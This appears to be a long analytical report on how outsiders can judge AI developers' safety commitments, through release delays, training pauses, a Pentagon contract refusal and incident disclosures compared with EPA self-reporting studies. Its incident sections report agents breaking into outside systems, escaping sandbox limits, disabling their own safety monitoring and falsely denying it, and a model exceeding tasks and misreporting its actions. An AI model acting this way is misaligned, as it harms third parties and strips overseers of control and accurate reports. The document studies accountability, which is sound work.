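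Anthropic appears to have given up much more by delaying Claude. The company had a working version of its chatbot in the summer of 2022 but released it only in March 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had created a mass market. A CSET paper used the release of language models as one of its three case studies of costly signals, and credited Anthropic with avoiding the rush that ChatGPT set off. Helen Toner, who wrote the paper with two others, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

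The sacrifice probably looked smaller in 2022 than it does now, because hardly anyone knew how popular a chatbot would be. OpenAI itself launched ChatGPT as a research preview. Anthropic was also a young company with few staff to run a consumer product, so it might have been slow to launch anyway. Internal documents could settle this if they showed that a launch was ready and that Anthropic cancelled it for safety reasons. The public has only an explanation from 2023, and a company can describe almost any past delay as caution.

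Anthropic delayed selling Claude until a rival had a similar product. That is consistent with its stated reason for waiting, which was to avoid starting a race. But the delay is therefore poor evidence of what Anthropic does when a competitor is already selling the same thing.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic had concluded that a broad release would be irresponsible because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. It instead gave selected technology companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defences before attackers had similar tools.

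About two months later, Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with safety guardrails. Anthropic therefore gave up roughly two months of general sales of its best model, while it continued to sell its older ones.

The marketing explanation is strongest here, because calling a model dangerous also suggests that it is powerful. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an essay in the technology and business newsletter Stratechery, sympathises with people who think Anthropic frightens the public to sell its models. Soon after Fable came out, someone found a way round its guardrails, and the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone but argued that the bypass had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could find too. The essay asks why a company that believed its own warnings would release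 Fable, or fight a government that was taking them seriously.

Its answer is that Anthropic sincerely believes what it says about safety, and that acting on these beliefs has repeatedly been good for business. This explanation is more worrying than cynicism for anyone trying to predict what the company will do. If the safer decision has also been the profitable one every time, even a sincere company has not shown which it would choose when safety and profit conflict.

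A company that only wanted publicity would have no reason to keep holding the model back after the headlines appeared, or to let sceptical outsiders check whether the danger was real. Anthropic gave the model to other companies, which could compare its claims with what they found in their own software. But two months of holding the model back is too short to rule out marketing as the motive.

A shortage of computing capacity could also explain the decision. Stratechery notes that demand for AI computing exceeds supply, and cites an estimate that a $200 Claude subscription bought $8,000 worth of use. Offering an even larger model on those terms might have been ruinous. But a company that is only short of chips can charge a very high price and sell to anyone who will pay. Anthropic chose users for their ability to defend important systems, which fits the security explanation better. It could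 provide stronger evidence by publishing when the extra chips arrived and when the guardrails passed their tests. Outsiders could then see which of the two had delayed the release.

The days in June when both models were offline should not count as restraint, because the government had ordered Anthropic to restrict them.

### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, earlier in 2026, is a better test because the department stated the penalty in advance. According to Stratechery, the department wanted to use Claude for anything legal. Anthropic refused to give up two limits, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In late February the department threatened to end Anthropic's contract, worth up to $200 million, and to label the company a supply-chain risk, which could make defence contractors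 stop using its products. Anthropic still refused, the government carried out its threats, and the company sued.

Giving up the $200 million contract was not a large sacrifice for Anthropic. Its revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $65 billion by the end of July, according to the Chinese business journalist 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. At that rate, the contract was worth little more than a day's revenue, although the company was earning much less in February. The label was a greater threat than the lost contract, because Anthropic could not know how many customers it would lose.

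The refusal turned out to be popular. Claude reached the top of Apple's American download chart within days, and Anthropic's revenue continued to grow. But a sacrifice should be judged by what the company could expect when it made the decision. Anthropic risked being blacklisted by its own government, which makes advertising an unlikely motive. Fear of losing staff is a more plausible one, since many people joined Anthropic for its principles. That pressure will probably still exist the next time someone asks the company to drop these limits, so the refusal has some predictive value even if the motive was partly selfish.

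The refusal was also narrow. Anthropic wanted to keep the rest of its military business, and American newspapers reported in March that the armed forces were using Claude in the war with Iran, through software from the contractor Palantir. The Future of Life Institute counts Anthropic among the developers that have retreated from earlier bans on military use. People who oppose military AI in general therefore have little reason to be reassured. Anthropic took a considerable risk to defend two limits, which is evidence that it will keep those two and perhaps others like them.

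Stratechery criticises the company from the opposite direction. When Anthropic launched Fable, it said it would secretly make the model less useful to people developing competing AI models. It soon dropped the plan and now openly passes such requests to an older model. Stratechery saw the plan as confirming what some critics had feared during the dispute with the Pentagon, that Anthropic might quietly alter its product to get its way. The plan was a bad one, and the objection to it is fair. It does not make the refusal any less costly, but it shows that a company can stand by its principles and still not be open with its customers.

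### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI's own statement confirms reports of the training pause it announced on 18 August 2026. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, dates the pause to late July, after OpenAI discovered that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of the announcement. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the company had never before paused any part of development over safety.

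OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, but it had written a rule beforehand for only one of them. Its framework already had a rule for models at the Critical level, including models the company did not plan to release. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and that it was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. The existing rule can explain the hold on Astra, but not the pause that began in July in response to the break-in.

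The hold on Astra was short. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI intended to release the model eventually, and on 1 September Fortune (2026) reported that the company would limit the release because of the risk of hacking. Two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed and said the company had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions.

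Outsiders can see only part of what this cost OpenAI. Experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the inference computing it covered, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the company would not pass this on to customers. The investigation cost very little compared with the $12.3 billion that, according to 刘, OpenAI had just lost from operations in a single quarter. The delay to future models may have cost far more, and it came at a bad time. OpenAI's revenue that quarter was $6.7 billion, Anthropic's was more than $11.5 billion, and investors were complaining. But OpenAI continued to sell its existing products, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the pause would affect only later releases.

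刘 reports that some people online called the pause marketing, while others suspected it was a cover story for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily dismiss the second suspicion, but an outside auditor could check it against the training records without publishing any secrets. OpenAI would probably have redesigned a failed run, but if it had stopped a healthy run for safety reasons, it could have restarted from the same point once the new controls passed their tests.

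Legal exposure is a more convincing explanation for the July pause. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company's systems while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. If OpenAI had kept training the same way and a second break-in had followed, a court or an investor would have found that hard to forgive. A company motivated only by this fear would neglect precautions where no one was likely to sue.

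There is some evidence that OpenAI's caution extends further. In an account of models that work alone for long periods, OpenAI said that after an internal model misbehaved, it built new tests and monitoring before restoring limited access to the model. Fortune also reported that the company had deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role in the Hugging Face attack. Concern about liability could still explain the deactivation, but OpenAI's response to the misbehaving model looks more like ordinary caution.

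Keeping staff was another consideration. Several of OpenAI's senior safety people had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. He still considered the effort legitimate. Toner, who is no longer on OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign and argued that a developer should take as long as it needs to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than wait for a fixed period.

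OpenAI soon had to pause again. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn reported that the company stopped training its most advanced models, this time until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked the system further itself. This is closer to what Toner recommended. But the second pause was necessary because the security improvements made after the first were not good enough, so it strengthens the evidence less than a second pause normally would. The two pauses show that OpenAI reacts when something goes wrong, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop before something does.

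Anthropic, meanwhile, had said in August that the safeguards in its 186-page risk report made a pause unnecessary. Axios called this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more publicly cautious of the two. In early July, anyone going by the companies' reputations would probably have guessed wrong about which would pause first.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and tended to go beyond the assigned task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it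 stayed within what it was authorised to do and one of whether it reported its actions accurately.

This cancellation is harder to explain as marketing than holding back Mythos was, because admitting that a model lies about what it has done doesn't flatter it the way calling it too powerful to release does. OpenAI also confirmed the cancellation only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it.

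The better rival explanation is that the product was not ready. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that people had expected a major improvement, especially in working without human help. Customers who give an agent access to their files and accounts do not want one that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. On this view, OpenAI withdrew a defective product and would have done the same if it cared only about sales.

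The launch of GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later is a small point against that view. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that early testers had complained of pointless loops, tasks abandoned too soon and confusing answers. OpenAI replied that some of them had missed last-minute improvements, but it acknowledged that the experience could still be improved. If ordinary flaws like these did not stop that release, in September OpenAI probably treated deception as worse than an ordinary flaw. A clearer test would be a model that customers loved but that failed a safety test they would never notice.

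The cancellation in effect meant that OpenAI gave up only several weeks of sales of one improvement. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old and still on sale, and two other models in the 6.1 series, Sol and Terra, reached the public before GPT-6.2. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October for Terra, includes sections on whether that model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users, so the company was at least reporting on similar problems. By November OpenAI was offering a new frontier model for customers' "hardest projects" (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

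It is also unclear how much the decision limited use of the model inside the company. A developer can decline to sell a model and still use it to write code or to help train the next one. Jain said that OpenAI wanted development to be safe whether a model stayed inside the company or went to users. Outsiders would learn more if OpenAI also said who could still use GPT-6.1 Astra and for what.

### Before and after a rival has the same thing

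With GPT-2, the first Claude and Mythos, the developer believed it was ahead when it decided to wait, which makes these cases weaker evidence than they seem. Waiting can still cost a leading company the profits of being first. But its customers cannot get the same thing elsewhere, and it can end the delay if a competitor comes close.

A company that waits after a rival has launched an equivalent product loses customers every week, and some may never return. Its restraint also does less good, because people who want the dangerous capability can get it from the rival. This gives the company a stronger argument for launching. The escape clauses that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote into their frameworks applied to this situation. So even if a company has a long record of restraint while ahead, outsiders still have to guess what it would do once a rival has launched.

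A company should not lose much trust for releasing a product it had held back once its rivals have made the restraint pointless. Anthropic's decision to sell Claude in 2023 is a reasonable example. But the company usually decides for itself whether a rival's product is equivalent. If a rival has a similar chatbot but much better safeguards, the rival's release is a poor excuse. A developer could make its restraint more informative by saying in advance which rival capabilities would lead it to release, and then showing that they had appeared.

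The Pentagon refusal fits the after-a-rival case best. The department could turn to other developers, and OpenAI reached an agreement with it the same night. Anthropic therefore had good reason to think that refusing would not keep the military from using AI and might give the business to a competitor. That makes the refusal more informative about how much Anthropic cares about those two limits than if Anthropic had been the only possible supplier. GPT-6.1 Astra is a mixed case because OpenAI had strong competitors but could still sell a recent model of its own in the meantime, which made waiting much easier.

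### A stand taken now and a promise to take one later

After Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited the company for its conduct towards the Pentagon. He wrote that he had much more hope for a developer taking "this particular stand right now" than for one promising to take a stand later.

He is clearly right in one sense, because when a company refuses a contract today, nobody has to estimate whether it will follow through. Before a promise about next year comes due, managers may change, money may run short or a rival may catch up, and the company can rewrite the promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Anthropic had no such chance to wait and see in its dispute with the Pentagon.

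But the claim doesn't show that a company's stand today is good evidence of how it will act tomorrow. A company can refuse where refusing is popular or easy and stay quiet elsewhere, and outsiders see only the refusals. If ten situations called for restraint and a company took a stand in the two that suited it, its record of stands would look excellent. A promise specifies the occasion in advance, so when the occasion comes, everyone can see whether the company keeps or breaks it.

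A promise also lets rivals and employees plan around it. An unexpected stand may be admirable, but it comes too late to help them plan.

A written limit and a refusal to drop it are stronger evidence together than either is alone. Anthropic's usage policy already restricted surveillance and weapons before the department made its demand. If it hadn't, outsiders might have suspected the company of inventing a principle to get out of a bad contract. The refusal mattered too, because until then the limit was one more untested promise. Mowshowitz's point is therefore a good reason to give little credit to promises alone, but not to give up on them.

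He also promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that was importantly costly. Anthropic's recent training delay could plausibly qualify. But critics' promises have the same weaknesses as companies' promises. He did not say how long "extended" was or how much cost would be enough, so reasonable people could disagree about whether he should now admit he was wrong.

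### When restraint is strong evidence

Restraint is strong evidence only if it has a large and visible cost. Outsiders should compare the cost with the company's income and judge it by what the company could have known at the time. Anthropic risked a large loss when it was threatened with blacklisting, even though it came out of it well. Delaying GPT-2 did not cost OpenAI much, and outsiders can't tell how much its August pause cost because they don't know how much later its next models will arrive. A company that wants credit for a delay could publish the planned date, the new date and an estimate of the lost revenue, and let an auditor check them.

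The company must also have been free to decide otherwise. A government order, a shortage of chips or a product that customers would have rejected removes most of that freedom. A serious accident also puts pressure on a company to pause, though not quite as much as an order does, so a pause before an accident deserves more credit than the same pause after one.

A company should record specific safety reasons for holding back a model beforehand, because this makes it harder to pass off an ordinary delay as a safety decision. OpenAI's 2018 charter predicted only that the company would publish less, whereas its 2025 framework tied safeguards during development to a named danger level. In August 2026 the company said it would also require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which gave some warning of the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. But it didn't publish a passing score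 for that requirement, so nobody outside the company could have predicted that this model would fail.

Repeated restraint matters most when each occasion requires a greater sacrifice than the last. OpenAI's two pauses and its cancelled release came within about ten weeks, during one run of security failures, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. They also cost OpenAI relatively little because it had other models to sell. If OpenAI held back another model in 2027, for longer and without a recent accident, that decision would add more to its record than these three combined.

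The Pentagon refusal comes closest to meeting these conditions, because Anthropic faced a serious threat that it could have avoided by signing, and its limits were already in writing. But that dispute was about how a customer could use a model, not whether to build or release one. No developer has yet held back a finished model for many months, under a test it had published in advance, while a competitor was selling something just as good. Until one does, outsiders should expect developers to accept short delays and defend particular limits, but be much less confident that they would give up a lead.

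## Disclosure of incidents and failures

OpenAI's first training pause followed a break-in that the company itself disclosed. The disclosure showed that the company's models had done something they should not have done, but also that the company had noticed and told people. Anyone who trusts OpenAI more afterwards is assuming that its detection and disclosure of the incident predict its future conduct better than the incident itself does.

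For *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) asked inspectors at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about companies that report their own violations, and the inspectors disagreed. One said she would be less suspicious of such a company. Another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes a mistake in one area is "probably making mistakes in other areas".

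### What happened to facilities that confessed

Toffel and Short tested which inspector was right using the Audit Policy, which the EPA launched in 1995 to encourage self-policing, in which companies find and correct their own violations. A company that finds a violation must tell the agency within 21 days, normally fix it within 60 days and take steps to prevent another. In return, the agency waives the punitive part of the fine, or three quarters of that part if the company has no systematic audit programme. Repeated violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003.

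Disclosure under this policy should be a better signal than membership of a scheme like Responsible Care, because the company has to pay for continuing audits and draws the regulator's attention to itself. A company with worse things to hide would have reason to avoid that attention.

Toffel and Short matched each facility that had disclosed with others in the same industry that had not. Matched facilities also had to have identical records of inspections, violations and enforcement actions under the Clean Air Act in each of the two preceding years. The sample had 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed. Toffel and Short followed each one from two years before the disclosure to five years after it.

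Toffel and Short's main outcome was the number of accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as a spill from a ruptured tank. This was sensible because good internal audits should catch a badly maintained tank before it bursts. Only some facilities had to report these releases, so the test used only part of the sample. Toffel and Short compared the change in releases at each disclosing facility with the change at its matches, allowing for differences in employment and production.

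Facilities that disclosed later had 20% fewer accidental releases than they otherwise would have had, or about 0.35 fewer a year in a group that had averaged 1.7. Their odds of having any release in a given year fell by 43%. Before the disclosures, their trend was indistinguishable from the comparison group's. On average, then, disclosure was a sign that a facility would have fewer accidents, but the improvement was modest, and the typical discloser could still expect more than one a year.

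The improvement was concentrated among facilities with clean records, meaning no citations in the year of disclosure or the two years before, whose releases fell by 23%. Releases from facilities with at least one citation fell by 7%, which could easily have been chance. EPA inspectors seem to have made the same distinction. They visited disclosers with clean records 23% less often than similar facilities that had not disclosed, but did not noticeably reduce their visits to disclosers with citations.

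The evidence for this split is weaker than the evidence for the average result. If clean and cited facilities had responded alike, a gap in releases as large as the one Toffel and Short found would still have appeared about 6% of the time, or 9% in a second version of the test. Researchers usually want less than 5%. In the abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, Toffel and Short (2011) reported that disclosing firms had improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, but they did not mention past records. The split, which comes from the working paper, is therefore a plausible refinement of the more reliable average result.

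The facilities also reported their own releases, so a fall in the figures might mean that they reported less. This worry isn't very serious, since a facility that has just started auditing itself should notice more spills. Matching also can't rule out that a new manager arrived, disclosed an old violation and cleaned the place up. In that case the disclosure wouldn't have caused the improvement, but it would still have been a good sign.

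No AI developer has a compliance history like the ones in this study, because no agency has spent years inspecting AI companies. Nearly all of them would count as clean under the study's definition because nobody was issuing citations, so a clean record would not be evidence of good conduct.

### Companies mostly confess to small things

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compares about 3,400 violations that companies disclosed under the EPA's Audit Policy between 1994 and 1999 with violations the agency found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report something or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations and 17.0% of the others. The fines proposed for the disclosed violations, before any discount, averaged $5,674. For violations the EPA found, they averaged $17,800 when the agency handled the case itself and more than $500,000 when it went to court.

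In one batch of disclosures that the EPA publicised, 511 of the 600 violations came from the telephone company GTE, which had failed to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites.

Part of this pattern follows from the rules, since the policy excluded violations that caused serious harm. Pfaff and Sanchirico also traced part of it to the way the EPA calculates fines. One part of a fine takes back what the company gained by breaking the law, and the other part is punishment. Confessing removes only the punishment. A company that cares only about money will therefore confess when

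chance of being caught anyway > 1 − punitive share of the fine

GTE had saved little by not filing its forms, so punishment made up 98% of its fine, and confessing made financial sense if the chance of being caught was above 2%. If a company has saved so much by not installing pollution controls that punishment is only a third of its fine, confessing makes financial sense only if the chance of being caught is above two-thirds. The total size of the fine doesn't affect either decision.

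They also suggest that some companies may disclose hundreds of paperwork violations to satisfy the regulator and distract it from something worse, but they could not test this with their data. They also could not tell how many companies found a serious problem, fixed it and told nobody, which might be a good result for the environment.

Toffel and Short's results suggest that these confessions had some value. They measured actual chemical releases, which fell at facilities whose confessions under the same policy had probably been mostly about paperwork. A trivial confession can be informative if it shows that somebody is checking. But outsiders should not use the seriousness of what a company admits to judge the seriousness of what it has done.

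### Confessing before someone else tells

The chance of being caught matters as much in that formula as the fine does, so companies should disclose violations more readily when they expect an inspection. Toffel and Short cite earlier work, including their own, in which facilities were more likely to disclose after more inspections and enforcement actions. But *Corporate Self Policing and the Environment* found no evidence of this effect when it compared 551 companies that had used the Audit Policy with a random sample of 551 that had not. Every company in the second group, however, had been caught breaking an environmental law during the same period. Inspectors had presumably caught many of them, which would make any effect of inspections hard to see. The evidence that inspections and enforcement increase disclosure seems somewhat stronger to me than the evidence against it.

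AI developers mostly face no fine that they could reduce by confessing, but the same reasoning applies to bad publicity. Suppose an incident does 30% less damage to a company's image if the company confesses it than if someone else exposes it. A company that cares only about its image will then confess when it thinks the chance of exposure is above 70%. If critics treat both cases equally harshly, it will never confess. The press did something similar with missed climate targets, covering only the firms that had admitted missing them.

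A disclosure is the strongest evidence of candour when the company could probably have kept the incident secret. A disclosure required by law shows mainly that the company obeys that law, and one made after a journalist or a victim already had the story shows even less.

### The AI incidents of 2026

OpenAI has disclosed some incidents voluntarily and others only when forced to, sometimes within days of each other. In early September 2026, Reuters reported that the company's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum. According to MacDonald (2026), in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI had not disclosed the hijacking, and it responded only after the report appeared.

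On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, its first reports under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was also introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally. *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the six incidents had prompted the change.

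The timing suggests that the prospect of exposure also influenced OpenAI. Less than two weeks earlier, a news agency had shown that outsiders could find such incidents without the company's help, so it had good reason to expect more to come out. OpenAI may have been working on the framework since the Hugging Face break-in, and only its internal records could show whether that work began before the news agency's findings. Either way, OpenAI's reports are weaker evidence of candour than they would have been in August.

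The six incidents do not look like the self-reported paperwork violations that Pfaff and Sanchirico found. In one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data, and labelled two incidents "critical". Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company had not discovered or disclosed those two until months after they happened. By then it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June.

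The breach of an Australian Medicare data portal shows why such delays matter. An OpenAI agent got into the portal in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Until September, the people responsible for the portal could not investigate the breach or close the gap, because they did not know about either.

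On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that OpenAI thought the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. This is probably the company's most informative disclosure. The agents had interfered with OpenAI's own monitoring, so there was no outside victim to complain, and a company worried only about its image might have waited until it had a better explanation. OpenAI's employees do talk to journalists, so the incidents might have become public anyway, but that must have been less likely than with a break-in at another company.

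Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had carried on recklessly. Anthropic deserves some credit for this, since it could easily have blamed everything on the configuration mistake, which would have been less embarrassing for an AI company than a fault in its model. The four cases do not include a separate one that British government testers reported, so Anthropic's list was not a complete account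 of what outsiders knew.

A month later, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covered the case, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

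Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) appeared in August, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) in September. By then both OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted to similar incidents, which made it easier for other companies to do the same and gave reporters a reason to ask them about it. The later admissions are therefore somewhat weaker evidence, although Meta and Google may have discovered their incidents later. Confirming an incident is also weaker evidence than announcing one if somebody else raised it first.

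### Why counting incidents misleads

The number of incidents a developer publishes depends on how hard it looks for them and how many it chooses to publish, as well as on how often its models misbehave. Comparing counts alone would make OpenAI, with 19 published cases, look far worse than Google, even if its models misbehaved no more often.

Suppose one developer has 20 incidents in three months, finds 18 and publishes all 18. Another has 100 incidents, finds 20 and publishes 10. The second developer has five times as many incidents but publishes only about half as many reports. If the first developer had the same number of incidents in those months a year earlier but found and published only nine, its published count has doubled without any change in how its models behave.

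The number of incidents also depends on what counts as one incident. Pfaff and Sanchirico suspected that the EPA had counted each of GTE's unreported batteries as a separate violation. Google's break-ins at three companies could likewise be one incident or three. Reports also arrive in batches. Most of the cases OpenAI had published by mid-October dated from May or June, so a chart by publication date would show an autumn surge in misbehaviour that actually happened in the spring. A developer that runs a million agents will have more incidents than an equally careful one that runs a thousand, so any count needs to be divided by the amount of use.

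Outside investigators could estimate how many incidents a developer has missed if it gave them its raw activity logs. They could use the method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, which is to catch and mark some fish, then see how many in a second catch are already marked. Suppose the first developer has found 18 incidents, and the investigators find 10, including nine of those 18. The estimated total is 18 × 10 ÷ 9, or 20. If the second developer has found 20 incidents, and the investigators' 10 include only two of them, the estimate is 20 × 10 ÷ 2, or 100.

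The method assumes that each search is as likely to find one incident as another. But both searches will catch the blatant ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The method would still be much better than comparing press releases. Investigators could also check how many of the incidents the company had found but not published.

### Better measures

Delay is the easiest thing to measure if a company publishes separate dates for when an incident happened, when the company discovered it, when it told the victim and when it told the public. Delay before discovery is a sign of poor monitoring, and delay after discovery is a sign of poor candour. Complaints about the 2026 incidents, including those from the Philadelphia police, often didn't distinguish between the two. If OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach in June, it waited more than two months to tell the government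 affected. If it found out only in September, it may have reported promptly, but its monitoring had missed a breach of a government health system all summer. Both failings are serious, and they need different remedies.

The EPA's limits of 21 days to disclose and 60 days to correct would be a reasonable starting point for AI companies. A developer might need longer before publishing details that attackers could use, but it should not delay telling the victim. Because the EPA's clock starts at discovery, a company could put off the deadlines by not looking for problems, so an evaluation must also score how long a problem went undiscovered.

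Someone outside the company should judge how severe an incident was, since the company has an interest in the answer. They should consider the harm the model could have caused as well as the harm it did cause. A false murder tip that ends up as spam does no damage, but the same behaviour might have sent detectives after an innocent person. Outsiders could also use Pfaff and Sanchirico's comparison to check whether the incidents a company reports are milder than those that other people find. If they are much milder, the company may be choosing which ones to disclose.

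Who found an incident is a good clue to how well a company polices itself. The German forum case counts against OpenAI because Reuters made it public. The case that British testers reported is harder to score, since a developer that invites outsiders to test its models should expect them to find problems, and penalizing it would discourage such invitations. It is more worrying when a victim or journalist finds the incident, and more worrying still when the company already knew and had said nothing.

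A report should also explain what the company changed and who confirmed that the change worked. Cutting off internet access, as Anthropic did for its evaluations, is a blunt fix, but an auditor could verify it in an afternoon. New monitoring is harder to assess. The obvious test is to put the model back in the situation where it misbehaved, with the new controls in place, and have someone outside the company watch. The companies that disclosed violations in Toffel and Short's study had promised to keep auditing themselves, which may well be why their disclosures predicted their later conduct, so a report without continuing checks deserves less weight.

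Recurrence is the closest of these measures to what outsiders want to predict. The incident behind OpenAI's second training pause should count as a partial recurrence, because a model had again got past the limits of its environment, as in the Hugging Face break-in. To judge recurrence fairly, outsiders have to go by when each incident happened rather than when it was announced. Anthropic's false police tip came out in October, after the company's earlier disclosures, but it happened in July, probably before the company had announced any of its break-ins, so it cannot show whether the later fixes worked.

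## Advocacy and lobbying

Most of the large American developers have at some point asked governments to regulate AI. Elon Musk's record is a reason to doubt that a company that asks for rules will obey them. In 2024 Musk publicly supported SB 1047, a California safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. A year later his company, xAI, released a coding model that scored far above the limit on dishonesty that xAI had published the week before.

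Anthropic is the best example on the other side, since it has backed more of these bills than any other developer and ranks first in the Future of Life Institute's index. But supporting safety laws slightly raises a company's grade in the index, whether or not the company follows them. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI companies that call for regulation break fewer rules, and so far there have been few binding rules to break. The remaining evidence is individual cases and research on industries with a longer history of lobbying.

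### Four ways to take a position

Signing a general statement of concern is the easiest form of advocacy. In 2023 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and two co-founders of xAI signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies' grades in the 2026 index range from C+ to F. Signing required almost no sacrifice and obliged them to do nothing, so a signature is very weak evidence about whether a company keeps its promises.

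Support for a specific bill is harder to fake than support for regulation in general, because the bill spells out duties the supporter would have to meet. But a company can praise a bill publicly while privately asking for changes, so its private comments are better evidence when they are available. US federal lobbying forms list the bills a company lobbied on and how much it spent, but not which side it took. Spending is a poor guide to a company's position. *Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying* (Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch, 2016) found that the cleanest and the dirtiest companies both spent more on climate lobbying than those in between.

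Political donations show which candidates a company or its leaders want to win. But they usually go through groups with several donors and several aims, which makes them weaker evidence.

### What OpenAI asked Europe for

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licences. He then toured world capitals calling for global regulation. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) compared these public appeals with documents that Time magazine had obtained from the European Commission. In a seven-page paper from September 2022, OpenAI had argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as "high risk" under the AI Act, a label that would require transparency, traceability and human oversight. It also asked officials to scrap an amendment that would have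 given the same label to systems whose text or images people might mistake for human work. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave makers of general-purpose models fewer duties.

OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal. Some of its requests made sense, such as being able to make urgent safety updates to a model without waiting for officials to assess it again. The paper also predated ChatGPT and came eight months before Altman's testimony, so the company may have changed its mind by then. Altman was also open about his dislike of the Act. In May 2023 he told reporters that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, though he soon took that back.

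In his 2023 testimony, Altman asked for a licensing agency that did not exist, while OpenAI asked for lighter duties in the one major AI law that legislators were writing. By 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, he was telling Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. His 2023 testimony was therefore a poor predictor of OpenAI's lobbying.

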